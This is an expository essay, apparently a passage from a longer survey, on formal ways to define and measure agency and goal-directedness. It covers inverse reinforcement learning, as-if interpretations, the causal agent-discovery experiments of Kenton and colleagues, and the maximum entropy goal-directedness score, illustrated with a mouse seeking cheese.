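People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies anything about how they ought to be.

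### Choosing the beliefs as well as the goal

McGregor and colleagues give the observer even more freedom by letting it choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. Their work is part of a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies what it means to treat something as if it were an agent and leaves open whether a true agent needs anything more.

A transducer represents a system by its outward behaviour alone. It produces an output, possibly at random, then receives an input and becomes another transducer, which produces the next output. For example, a mouse becomes a different transducer when it smells cheese on the left, because it will now behave differently.

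The observer then invents an environment, also a transducer, that takes the system's actions as inputs and returns what the system senses. At each step it may also give a success signal, which the system can't see. The observer may attribute this environment to the system if no other policy would be more likely than the system's to achieve success at least once in it. The invented environment describes both what the system believes and what it wants, and it doesn't have to resemble the real one.

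Every system has at least one interpretation under which its behaviour is optimal. In the "doom" environment, success never happens, so all policies have the same chance of success and all are optimal, as they would be under a zero utility function. An observer can therefore interpret a stone, a thermostat or a grandmaster as believing that success is impossible and acting optimally given that belief.

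An interpretation is more informative if the system's policy is the *only* optimal one, because someone who knew the attributed environment could then predict the system's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy has such an interpretation if and only if it is deterministic.

Every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal in some environment. The proof constructs an environment that tests whether the system follows the policy. The system has a 3/4 chance of success at each step as long as it does exactly what the policy would do, but a single departure makes later success impossible. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, while one that departs at its third action has a 1 in 64 chance of not having succeeded by then. The observer is in effect attributing to the system the belief that it must do exactly what it does, which is the kind of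 belief attributed to the lectern in Dennett's example.

A random policy can't be the only optimal one. It is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, but if cheese counted as success, always going toward it would be better. An observer using this framework can therefore interpret the mouse only as indifferent between its two moves, not as wanting cheese but sometimes making mistakes. Orseau and colleagues can interpret it the second way because their agent model includes an error rate.

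The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is deterministic, so its policy is the only optimal one for some attributed environment. The same would be true of an untrained copy with random weights. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes the result as in a sense a "no-go theorem", because optimal behaviour has no special feature that an observer could test for. This is why its authors question the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices.

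### Beliefs that assume failure

The beliefs an interpretation attributes to a system should also change reasonably as the system learns. McGregor and colleagues find that these beliefs can follow Bayes' rule, but with an unexpected addition.

Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once, and its first step succeeds 90% of the time. If the step succeeds, the system enters place X, where only action A brings another success. If it fails, the system enters place Y, where only action B brings success. The system can't tell X from Y. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, because the system has either already succeeded or is in Y, while choosing A leaves its chance at 90%. The best policy is therefore B, even though the system is probably in X.

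To make sense of this choice, the observer has to update the beliefs attributed to the system using what the system has done and sensed, along with the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet. The system has no evidence for that assumption, and in this case it probably has succeeded. But if it has, nothing it does now matters, so it can plan as if it hasn't. McGregor and colleagues call this update "value-laden filtering" because it depends on the goal as well as the evidence.

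If a policy is optimal for an attributed environment, the rest of the policy is always optimal for the environment updated in this way. If it weren't, the system could have followed its original policy up to that point and then switched to a better continuation, so the original policy wouldn't have been optimal.

An observer who finds the extra assumption odd can avoid it by changing the attributed environment so that success never happens more than once. This leaves every policy's chance of success unchanged, and ordinary Bayesian updating is then enough. After the first step, the system is 90% sure that no further success is possible, and chooses B because it might be in Y. In the original interpretation, it was certain that it was in Y. The behaviour is the same under both interpretations, so an observer can't tell from it which of these beliefs the system has.

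### The driver who can't remember

The proof requires the system to be able to switch to the better continuation, which may take more memory than it has. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one, but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. The driver can only choose a probability *e* of leaving at each exit, and succeeds by continuing once and then leaving:

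chance of success = (1 − *e*) × *e*.

The chance of success is greatest when *e* is one half, where it is 1/4. Always leaving and never leaving both fail every time. The only optimal policy for a driver with no memory is therefore random. Without the limit on memory, at least one deterministic policy would be optimal.

Once the driver has passed the first exit, a policy of almost always leaving would be nearly certain to succeed. But the driver still leaves only half the time, so the rest of the policy isn't optimal for the updated environment. An observer can say that the driver wants the second exit, but can't also say that the driver's beliefs update by value-laden filtering. A similar failure can be constructed for systems with larger but fixed memories.

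The interpretation also depends on which alternatives the observer compares the system with. A driver who flips a coin at every exit is uniquely optimal for taking the second exit among drivers who have no memory, but is not uniquely optimal for any goal among all possible drivers. Any computer has limited memory, so an observer who interprets an AI system this way has to decide which limits to take into account.

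### Reading beliefs from internal states

Earlier work in the same programme interpreted a system's internal states, which rules out many interpretations that behaviour alone would allow. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state a belief, meaning a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world. The observer also supplies a model of how that feature produces the system's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system from one state to another, updating the old state's belief on that input by Bayes' rule gives the new state's belief.

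One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for each head and down by one for each tail. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two coins someone is tossing. If one coin lands heads 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3, each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them. If the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, each head triples the odds. Starting from even odds, the counter's states then represent these beliefs:

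| Heads minus tails | Probability of the heads-heavy coin (2/3 or 1/3) | Probability of the heads-heavy coin (3/4 or 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Both interpretations are consistent, and no examination of the counter could show which is correct. Virgo and colleagues suggest that wider evidence might, such as what the counter's designer intended or what evolution selected it for. The beliefs may also be consistent but wrong, since the counter would work the same way if its inputs had nothing to do with coins.

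Not every interpretation is consistent. Suppose a machine has finitely many states and any input could send it from any state to any other. After a given input, every state it might reach must represent the same belief, so the only consistent interpretations are trivial ones in which all states represent the same belief. The probabilities of these jumps don't matter, so a machine that moved to a random state once in a billion steps would be no easier to interpret. This standard is very strict for real hardware, and a test that allowed approximate updating would be more useful.

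*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the idea to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent acts to gain reward without seeing the full state of the world. A system counts as solving one if its states represent beliefs that update correctly and its output in each state is the best action given the belief. Biehl and Virgo construct a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of a hidden condition. The machine gives one output below 0.1188 and another above it, which is the optimal policy for a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The reward is only part of the observer's interpretation, and the machine never receives it.

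Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer already knows exactly how the machine works, as Dennett's Martians would. They ask only whether describing the machine as an agent is consistent, not whether the description improves prediction. They propose using the word "agent" for the machine together with its decision problem, so a machine with two consistent interpretations is part of two agents. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) has since connected interpretation maps to a principle in control theory that certain successful regulators must contain a model of what they have to counteract.

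Looking inside a system narrows the beliefs an observer can attribute to it more than it narrows the goals. A reward function that is zero everywhere still fits every machine, because it makes every output optimal.

### What could rank the interpretations

These results show that agents can't be sharply distinguished from non-agents by behaviour alone if the observer may attribute any goal, any beliefs and any degree of competence. Some interpretations may still be better than others, just as some of the infinitely many curves through ten points on a graph are much better guides to the eleventh. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which attributions are better. They doubt that it will often help to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must do exactly what it does, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation may provide a way to rank attributions.

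Preferring simpler interpretations rules out some of the worst ones. Describing the testing environment requires describing the system's whole policy, so the attributed belief doesn't shorten the description. "It wants cheese" shortens the description a great deal if the mouse finds cheese in thousands of different mazes. But preferring simplicity can't rule out the hard-coded planner, because the shortest description of the policy may itself be "whatever a cheese-seeker would do".

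Another constraint restricts the variables a goal may mention. If a goal can refer to where the cheese is but not to the mouse's own movements, the mouse can't have the goal of doing whatever its policy does.

Interventions can separate goals that happened to coincide, such as the cheese and the right-hand square, but only if the observer also limits which beliefs they attribute to the system. When the cheese moves and the mouse goes left, an observer who may attribute any belief to it can still say that it wants the right-hand square but thinks the squares have changed places. Requiring the mouse's beliefs to be roughly true, at least after it has had time to learn, rules this out. Dennett's procedure already includes such a requirement.

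None of these constraints rules out the explanation that the mouse is anti-rational and hates cheese. This explanation uses the same variables as the ordinary one, is almost as simple, and gives the same prediction for every intervention. Natural selection doesn't favour either explanation, because it acts on what the mouse does, which is the same under both. Someone who only wants to predict a system can safely ignore the difference, just as an engineer can describe the same program as minimising a loss or maximising its negative. The difference matters when the aim is to give people what they want, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann set out to solve. The observer then has to assume that people are more often right than wrong about how to get what they want.

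## Finding agents by causal experiment

An observer who only watches the icy mouse go right can't tell whether it is after the cheese or simply always turns right, but could find out by moving the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. They build on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, which they take to mean that agents would have acted differently if the reasons had been different.

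### Variables and the rules behind them

The icy mouse's causal graph has three variables: which way the mouse chooses to go, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables. Each has a mechanism variable, the rule for how it depends on its causes. For the mouse's choice, the mechanism is its policy. For its position, the mechanism is the ice, on which the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability *p* = 0.75. For whether it gets the cheese, the mechanism is where the cheese usually lies, which is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9.

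An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Lifting the mouse into the left square changes its position in a single run, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Spreading sand on the ice changes the mechanism in every run from then on, so the mouse can learn about it. To measure the mouse's policy, the experimenter waits until the mouse has stopped learning and then records many runs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which develops the models that Kenton and colleagues adapt, calls an intervention "pre-policy" if agents can take it into account when they choose their policies, and "post-policy" if they can't.

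Most causal models assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way however mountainous a country is. Agents are an exception, because an agent's policy depends on what its actions would bring about. In the graph, this appears as an arrow from the outcome's mechanism to the policy, in the opposite direction to the arrows leading from the action to the outcome.

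### Experiments on the icy mouse

Repeating the earlier calculation of the mouse's chances after changing the ice, the cheese or both gives four cases:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
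| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that wants cheese, and learns about each change, will switch to the left when *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1. It will also switch if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides to the side it didn't choose. If both happen, it will still go right. Its policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, so the graph gets an arrow from each of these mechanisms to the policy.

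These arrows don't yet show whether the mouse values its position or the cheese for its own sake. To find out, Kenton and colleagues use a *structural mechanism intervention*, which changes a variable's rule so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. The mouse's choice now has no effect on its chance of getting cheese, however slippery the floor is, so it stops responding to changes in the ice. It had responded to the ice only because its position affected whether it got the cheese.

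The experimenter can also cut the link between choice and position, for example by dropping the mouse in a random square regardless of what it chooses. The mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, because its choice no longer affects where it ends up.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from an outcome's mechanism to a policy *terminal* if it passes both kinds of test. The policy must keep responding to the mechanism after the experimenter cuts the outcome off from everything downstream, and must stop responding once the action has no effects. The arrow from the cheese is terminal because nothing in the graph is downstream of the cheese, but the arrow from the ice is not terminal. Terminal arrows show what an agent wants for its own sake, and the other arrows show what it cares about as a means to something else.

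A mouse that wanted to reach the right-hand square would instead ignore the location of the cheese. If *p* fell to 0.25, it would choose left, because that would take it to the right-hand square three times in four. It would still do this after the experimenter made the cheese independent of the mouse's position, so for this mouse the arrow from the ice is terminal.

The experiments show which variable matters to the mouse but not whether it wants more or less of it. A mouse that avoided cheese would have the same arrows as one that sought it, so the experiments can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational mouse. A related problem arises when two agents have opposite preferences about the same thing. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, imagine one agent that wants as many bicycles as possible to exist and another that wants as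 few as possible. If each agent had its own utility variable, the two variables would be connected by logic instead of by cause and effect. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a utility as a function of the variables in the graph.

### From experiments to a labelled graph

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into two algorithms. The first one draws the arrows:

1. For every ordered pair of variables, hold all the others fixed and vary one of the pair. Draw an arrow if the distribution of the other one changes.
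2. For every arrow between two mechanisms, make the cuts described above to find out whether it is terminal.

The other algorithm uses the finished graph to label the object-level variables:

1. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves it. Everything else is a chance variable.
2. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

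For the icy mouse, this makes the choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance variable.

The number of experiments grows quickly with the size of the graph. The mouse's graph has six variables, counting mechanisms, and so 30 ordered pairs. The algorithm may have to test each pair under every combination of values of the remaining variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 380 pairs and up to 262,144 combinations for each. When a reader asked how the algorithm scales, Kenton guessed that the work would grow with the square of the number of variables, which is right for the number of pairs but leaves out the combinations. Other discovery algorithms need fewer experiments but make further assumptions.

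A third algorithm does the reverse, converting a graph labelled with decisions and utilities into one with mechanisms. Under suitable conditions, each translation undoes the other. Dennett's physical and intentional stances are then, roughly, two ways of describing the same facts.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct graph, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent, if the system satisfies five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

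1. The decisions and utilities fall into separate clusters, one for each agent, and in every cluster the agent's decisions affect its own utilities.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent finds out and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, given what the other agents do.
3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always breaks the tie in the same way.
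4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The rule about ties matters because cutting a link often makes all choices equally good. Suppose a mouse changed its policy for no reason when the cheese moved, even after the experimenter had made its choice irrelevant. The algorithm would then classify the arrow from the cheese as non-terminal and fail to label the choice a decision.

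The theorem assumes a system made up of ideal agents and chance events, and shows that the algorithms will find those agents. It doesn't show that whatever passes the test is an agent, because the fourth assumption rules out non-agents that would pass. Calling something an agent because it passed therefore requires accepting the definition.

The algorithms can find a decision even when the system making it chooses imperfectly, as most real systems do. According to Kenton and colleagues, the graph only has to include something the agent cares about, and the experimenter has to be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy and let the agent respond to it. Under these conditions, the algorithms may also label some things as decisions that aren't. A clumsy mouse that picks the better side only 80% of the time would still be found to make a decision, because moving the cheese from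 right to left would cut the share of runs in which it turns right from 80% to 20%. But a mouse whose share fell from 80% to 79% would get the same arrow, because the algorithm records only whether the policy responds, not how much.

Two agents that share a utility violate the first assumption. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer from what the person does. The algorithm that draws the arrows gets them right, but the labelling algorithm reports a single agent because terminal arrows connect every decision to the same utility. Kenton and colleagues count this as a mistake. The game is about the robot learning something that only the person knows, so there is reason to count two agents, even if a team with one goal is in some ways a single agent.

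The algorithms also miss an agent whose choice benefits it only through another agent's reaction. Someone who keeps promises so that other people will trust them might be an example. If the graph contains no path from the promise-keeper's action to their own payoff, the algorithms label the action and the payoff as chance variables.

### One agent or two

Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, have two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose there are two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 3 and the right one gives 5. The critic learns these values, and the actor pulls the right lever.

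An experimenter now swaps the payments. If the critic can relearn, the actor will soon switch to the left lever. But the algorithm varies one thing at a time. To test whether the actor responds directly to the payments, the experimenter has to hold the critic's predictions at 3 and 5, and then the actor keeps pulling the right lever. The algorithms therefore report two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is

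−(reward − prediction)².

Neither of them is after reward.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had raised this kind of system as a problem for causal models of incentives. A seemingly reasonable graph that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward, although in practice it obviously tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues reply that this graph is wrong because their procedure finds two agents, and that the incentive analysis behind Christiano's example applies only to systems with one agent.

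Another accurate graph leaves out the critic and keeps only the action, the state of the world and the reward. In this graph the action does respond to the swapped rewards, because the critic still relearns even though the graph omits it. The algorithms then identify a single agent that wants reward. Kenton and colleagues presented both graphs as correct, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the simpler one is a valid abstraction of the other. This means that every intervention on the simpler model corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one, and the two models then agree about the variables they share. Someone who asks whether an actor-critic system wants reward therefore has to specify the level of detail at which they are describing it.

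However, changing the level of description doesn't always produce a non-trivial agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any variable counts as an agent if its utility is allowed to be constant, because everything it does is then optimal, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances. They prove that parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything can't make up a non-trivial agent at a higher level, as long as the higher-level description doesn't merge different values of the agent's inputs. For example, modelling a heap of rocks as a dam doesn't make it a non-trivial agent.

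Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well a group can be modelled as a single agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as an agent with its own utility function. Their baseline was to predict that pollution would stay at its original level. Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95% under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, a system designed to give voters an incentive to vote honestly, and by 89% when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating countries as agents increased the error by 9%. Whether it makes sense to say that a country "wants" less pollution may therefore depend on how the country votes.

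### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

By this definition, the rock that blocks the pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. But if a plumber had chosen the rock, the plumber would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together would pass the test.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the thermostat. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently.

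Once a reinforcement learning policy is frozen after training, it generally acts as if its actions still had the effects they had during training, even if the environment has changed. Retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the trained policy.

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues seems to be a case of this. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, the network would go on protecting its king, because its input includes the position but not the rules. If Stockfish had scored the training positions under the new rules, the network would have learned to do the opposite. The network does respond to each new position, but that only shows that its policy uses information about the board, whereas the definition depends on whether the policy itself would change.

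Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, took this reasoning further in reply to comments on a summary by Kenton and colleagues. Spinal reflexes would be different if they had evolved under other conditions, so a reflex is in a sense evolution's "decision", much as a thermostat's agency comes from its designers. Everitt contrasts reflexes and thermostats with "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. Humans are proper agents, but an ant that fights to save its queen probably isn't.

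In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that most people think of agents as physical objects, and that a thermostat combined with the history of its design is a strange object. The verdict on frozen policies is also awkward for AI safety. A frozen policy can pursue what it was trained to pursue very competently while conditions stay familiar, and someone deciding whether to deploy it wants to know about the policy rather than the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues partly accept this, saying that detecting goal-directed behaviour will often require including the process.

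One of their examples shows why a system's training history matters. Recommendation systems may push users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But if developers train the user model on past clicks, any change in how people react to recommendations will alter the model, and through it the system's policy. The system then adapts to how it influences people, so by this definition the influence is goal-directed. The original graph, which leaves out mechanisms, is the same whether or not developers train the model this way.

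### A language model told of changed consequences

Language models are harder to classify because their behaviour can change with the text in the prompt, even though a deployed model's weights are usually frozen. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases a graded notion of agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition. It rates the thermostat as having no adaptation. It places language models, which adapt to context without changing their parameters, below a robotic gripper that updates its policy after failed grasps, and well below humans, who can reflect on their strategies and replace them.

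Suppose a language model manages files with an "archive" command that saves a file and a "purge" command that destroys it. If an experimenter swaps the commands' effects without telling the model, and the model can't see the results, it will keep using "archive". This isn't evidence against the model being an agent, because a person in the same position would do the same.

If the prompt then explains that the two commands have swapped effects, and the model starts using "purge" to save files, its behaviour has responded to a change in the consequences of its actions. The prompt should describe only the effects, since a model told to use "purge" might just be following an instruction. The experimenter can also imitate the cut between position and cheese by adding that the user has complete copies of all the files elsewhere. If the model then stops adapting its choice of command to what the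 commands do, it was saving the files only to keep their contents for the user.

One could object that the model's policy hasn't changed, because its full rule for turning prompts into outputs is the same and the news about the commands is just another input, like a chess position. But this objection would also disqualify people as agents, since their brains are disposed to respond to news in certain ways before they hear it.

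An example in an appendix by Kenton and colleagues suggests a better answer. A gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines, using the result of one round to decide what to do in the next. Kenton and colleagues remove the earlier round from the graph, which leaves a direct arrow from the machines' payout rule to the gambler's policy. A modeller can likewise remove the prompt, treating it as the channel through which a language model learns that a mechanism has changed. A language model that adapts when told of the change would then count as an agent.

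This definition lets in some very simple devices. Many thermostats have a switch for heating or cooling. If an engineer installs a cooler and flips the switch, the thermostat controls it correctly, and one could say that the engineer has "told" it about the change. The difference seems to be that the switch can signal only one kind of change, which the designers foresaw, whereas people can describe all sorts of changes to a language model, including ones nobody had in mind when training it. A yes-or-no definition can't express this difference. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues instead treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to how many different changes in its environment or its goal.

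How well language models adapt in practice is an empirical question. A coding agent may call a library function the way it learned in pre-training and get an error, either because it made a typo or because a new version of the library works differently. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) concludes that, in such cases, reinforcement learning makes agents "decisive, not stubborn". Reinforcement learning can reward only actions that the agent tries, so whether an agent becomes stubborn depends on how often the right action already succeeds before this training and how much experience the training provides. Two models with the same design could meet the definition to different degrees because one had more chances to find out that the old action no longer worked.

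### What the observer still chooses

Causal experiments don't remove the observer. Kenton and colleagues have a section on the "relativism of variable types", which Abel and colleagues later drew on for their more general claim about frames. It explains that whether a variable is a decision, a utility or a matter of chance depends on which other variables are in the model. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. Three modellers each include different ones:

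| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Each row is a reasonable description. Someone designed the blueprint so that the readings would be correct, someone made the thermometer for the same reason, and someone drew the blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer. The rows don't contradict one another because "the mechanism of the thermometer" means something different when the blueprint is missing. It is the rule that turns blueprints into thermometers if the model includes the blueprint, and the probability of each kind of thermometer if it doesn't. All three modellers could run every experiment and agree on the results but still label the thermometer differently.

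Kenton and colleagues advise that the modeller should know exactly how to measure and intervene on every variable, including mechanisms, and that no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. This excludes badly formed models, but all three models of the thermometer seem to meet these conditions.

It is less clear whether the presence of agency also depends on the frame. Replying to a comment on his and his colleagues' summary of their paper, Kenton said he expected that leaving out detail would change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether there was any agency at all. He had no results on this, and he and his colleagues warn in the paper that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms discover agents. A narrow enough frame can hide an agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his grass with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler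 breaks, he has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

The observer also has to separate mechanisms from object-level variables. Ryan Carey, who has worked on causal models of incentives, pointed out that this division isn't given in nature, and doubted that there is an objectively right answer to what counts as a policy. Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but said it arises naturally whenever a situation repeats, as it does for the gambler. A mechanism is then whatever stays the same from round to round. Leventov objects that this fails for agents that can reflect, because a person may change their whole policy after a single event. If so, the line between a policy and a single choice depends partly on how long a stretch of behaviour the observer treats as one round.

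Finally, the observer needs a list of possible interventions. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) makes this list part of the definition of a causal system, so two observers who allow different interventions are, strictly speaking, studying different systems. It also requires whoever intervenes to be outside the system, meaning that nothing in the system can change what they do. An experimenter whose next test depends on a language model's last response doesn't meet this condition, unless the model of the system includes the experimenter.

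It also matters who knows about an intervention. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either all the agents know about it before choosing their policies or none of them do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each agent know about a different set of interventions. In one example, a hard-working person gains 5 units of utility from a job and loses 1 by getting a university degree. If the firm hires only graduates, this worker gets 4 units with a degree and 0 without one, and so goes to university. If the firm starts hiring everyone, a worker who knows about the change skips university and gets 5 units, while one who doesn't know still goes. An experimenter who changed the hiring rule in secret would therefore wrongly conclude that the worker wasn't studying in order to get a job.

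Leventov objected that a mechanism nobody can intervene on exists only in the modeller's imagination. Everitt answered that the experiments need only be possible in principle, because they mainly serve to make claims about agents precise. The definition therefore doesn't depend on which experiments a laboratory can run, but the choice of timescale becomes more important. MacDermott and colleagues note that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time. Only the person adapts in an experiment that lasts an afternoon, but the spinal reflex and the thermostat also adapt in one that lasts long enough for evolution or a team of designers to respond.

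## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test of Kenton and colleagues gives only a yes-or-no answer. Two members of that team, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later developed a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), with James Fox and Francesco Belardinelli. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

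### From a goal to a prediction

Because real systems make mistakes, MEG needs a model of a system that pursues its goal imperfectly, and it adapts one from inverse reinforcement learning. For a given utility function, the observer:

1. considers every average level of success that some policy could achieve;
2. finds the most random policy that achieves each level;
3. picks whichever of these policies best predicts what the system actually does;
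4. subtracts the score of an observer who gives every action the same probability.

A policy's entropy measures its randomness, and equals the average log loss of someone who knows the policy exactly. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time on each side, its policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats. It could also get the cheese 80% of the time overall by succeeding every time on the right and 60% of the time on the left, which has an average entropy of 0.34 nats. The observer predicts with the first policy, because wanting cheese doesn't explain why a mouse would be more reliable on the right.

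As a formula, the score is

MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( ln *m*(action | observation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *m* is any of the most random policies from step 2. The first logarithm is the negative log loss of *m*. The number of available actions is *n*, so the second logarithm is the score of a uniform guess. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is an average over the situations the system actually meets and what it does in them.

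For the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor is the policy that does the same:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

Other mice get these scores:

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score falls quickly as the mouse starts to make mistakes. One error in five costs it almost three quarters of the maximum.

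In a Markov decision process, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action, the most random policy takes each action with probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*). Here β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal, and is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for the 80% mouse. *Q* includes a bonus for randomness in later steps. Ramachandran and Amir assumed almost the same rule, but without this bonus. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives this kind of policy from axioms instead of from entropy, including the axiom that the odds between two actions shouldn't depend on which other actions are available.

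An algorithm finds the best β by comparing the model's average utility with the real system's. It raises β if the system does better and lowers β if the system does worse. The search can't get stuck at a wrong answer, because predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies. For a faultless mouse, β grows without limit, and the computed score approaches 0.69 but never reaches it.

### Rescaling, bounds and influence

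MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if someone adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except zero, so it doesn't matter whether cheese has a utility of 1 or 100. Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always goes to it. This seems right for AI safety, since a system that reliably works against its users is no less goal-directed than one that serves them. But it also means the score can't be used to rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational mouse.

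The score is provably never below zero and never above the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of actions available at each decision. A system that chooses uniformly at random scores zero. A system reaches the maximum if it follows a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy for the goal. Every policy is optimal for a utility function that is zero everywhere, but every system still scores zero for that goal, because the most random of these policies is a uniform guess.

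The third property is that a system scores zero for anything it can't influence. If every policy leads to the same expected utility, the only level of success to consider is that of a random policy.

A further theorem concerns variables that lie between an action and its outcome. The icy mouse can't see the cheese, and its choice affects its chance of getting cheese only through where it ends up. An observer can turn the goal of getting cheese into a goal about position by valuing each square at the chance of finding cheese there, which is 0.9 for the right-hand square and 0.1 for the left-hand one. Going right is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, as before. Every prediction that follows from the cheese goal also follows from this position goal, so the mouse's score for position is at least as high as its score for cheese.

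MacDermott and colleagues call position a pseudo-terminal goal in such a case. The theorem means that observers don't have to look far ahead, because an agent directed at what happens next week must also be directed at what happens tomorrow. It also means that observers can't use MEG to tell whether the icy mouse wants the cheese or the square. Kenton and colleagues make this distinction by cutting the link between the two.

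The theorem doesn't apply to the mouse that sees the cheese, because the cheese's location affects both the mouse's choice and the result. If that mouse always goes to the cheese, it scores 0.69 for cheese but zero for position, since it ends up on each side equally often.

### When nobody knows the goal

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. One option is to choose some target variables and consider every utility function that depends on them. If the only target is whether the mouse gets cheese, there are three kinds of goal: to get it, to avoid it, and not to care. The first two always score the same, and the third always scores zero. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters together with β.

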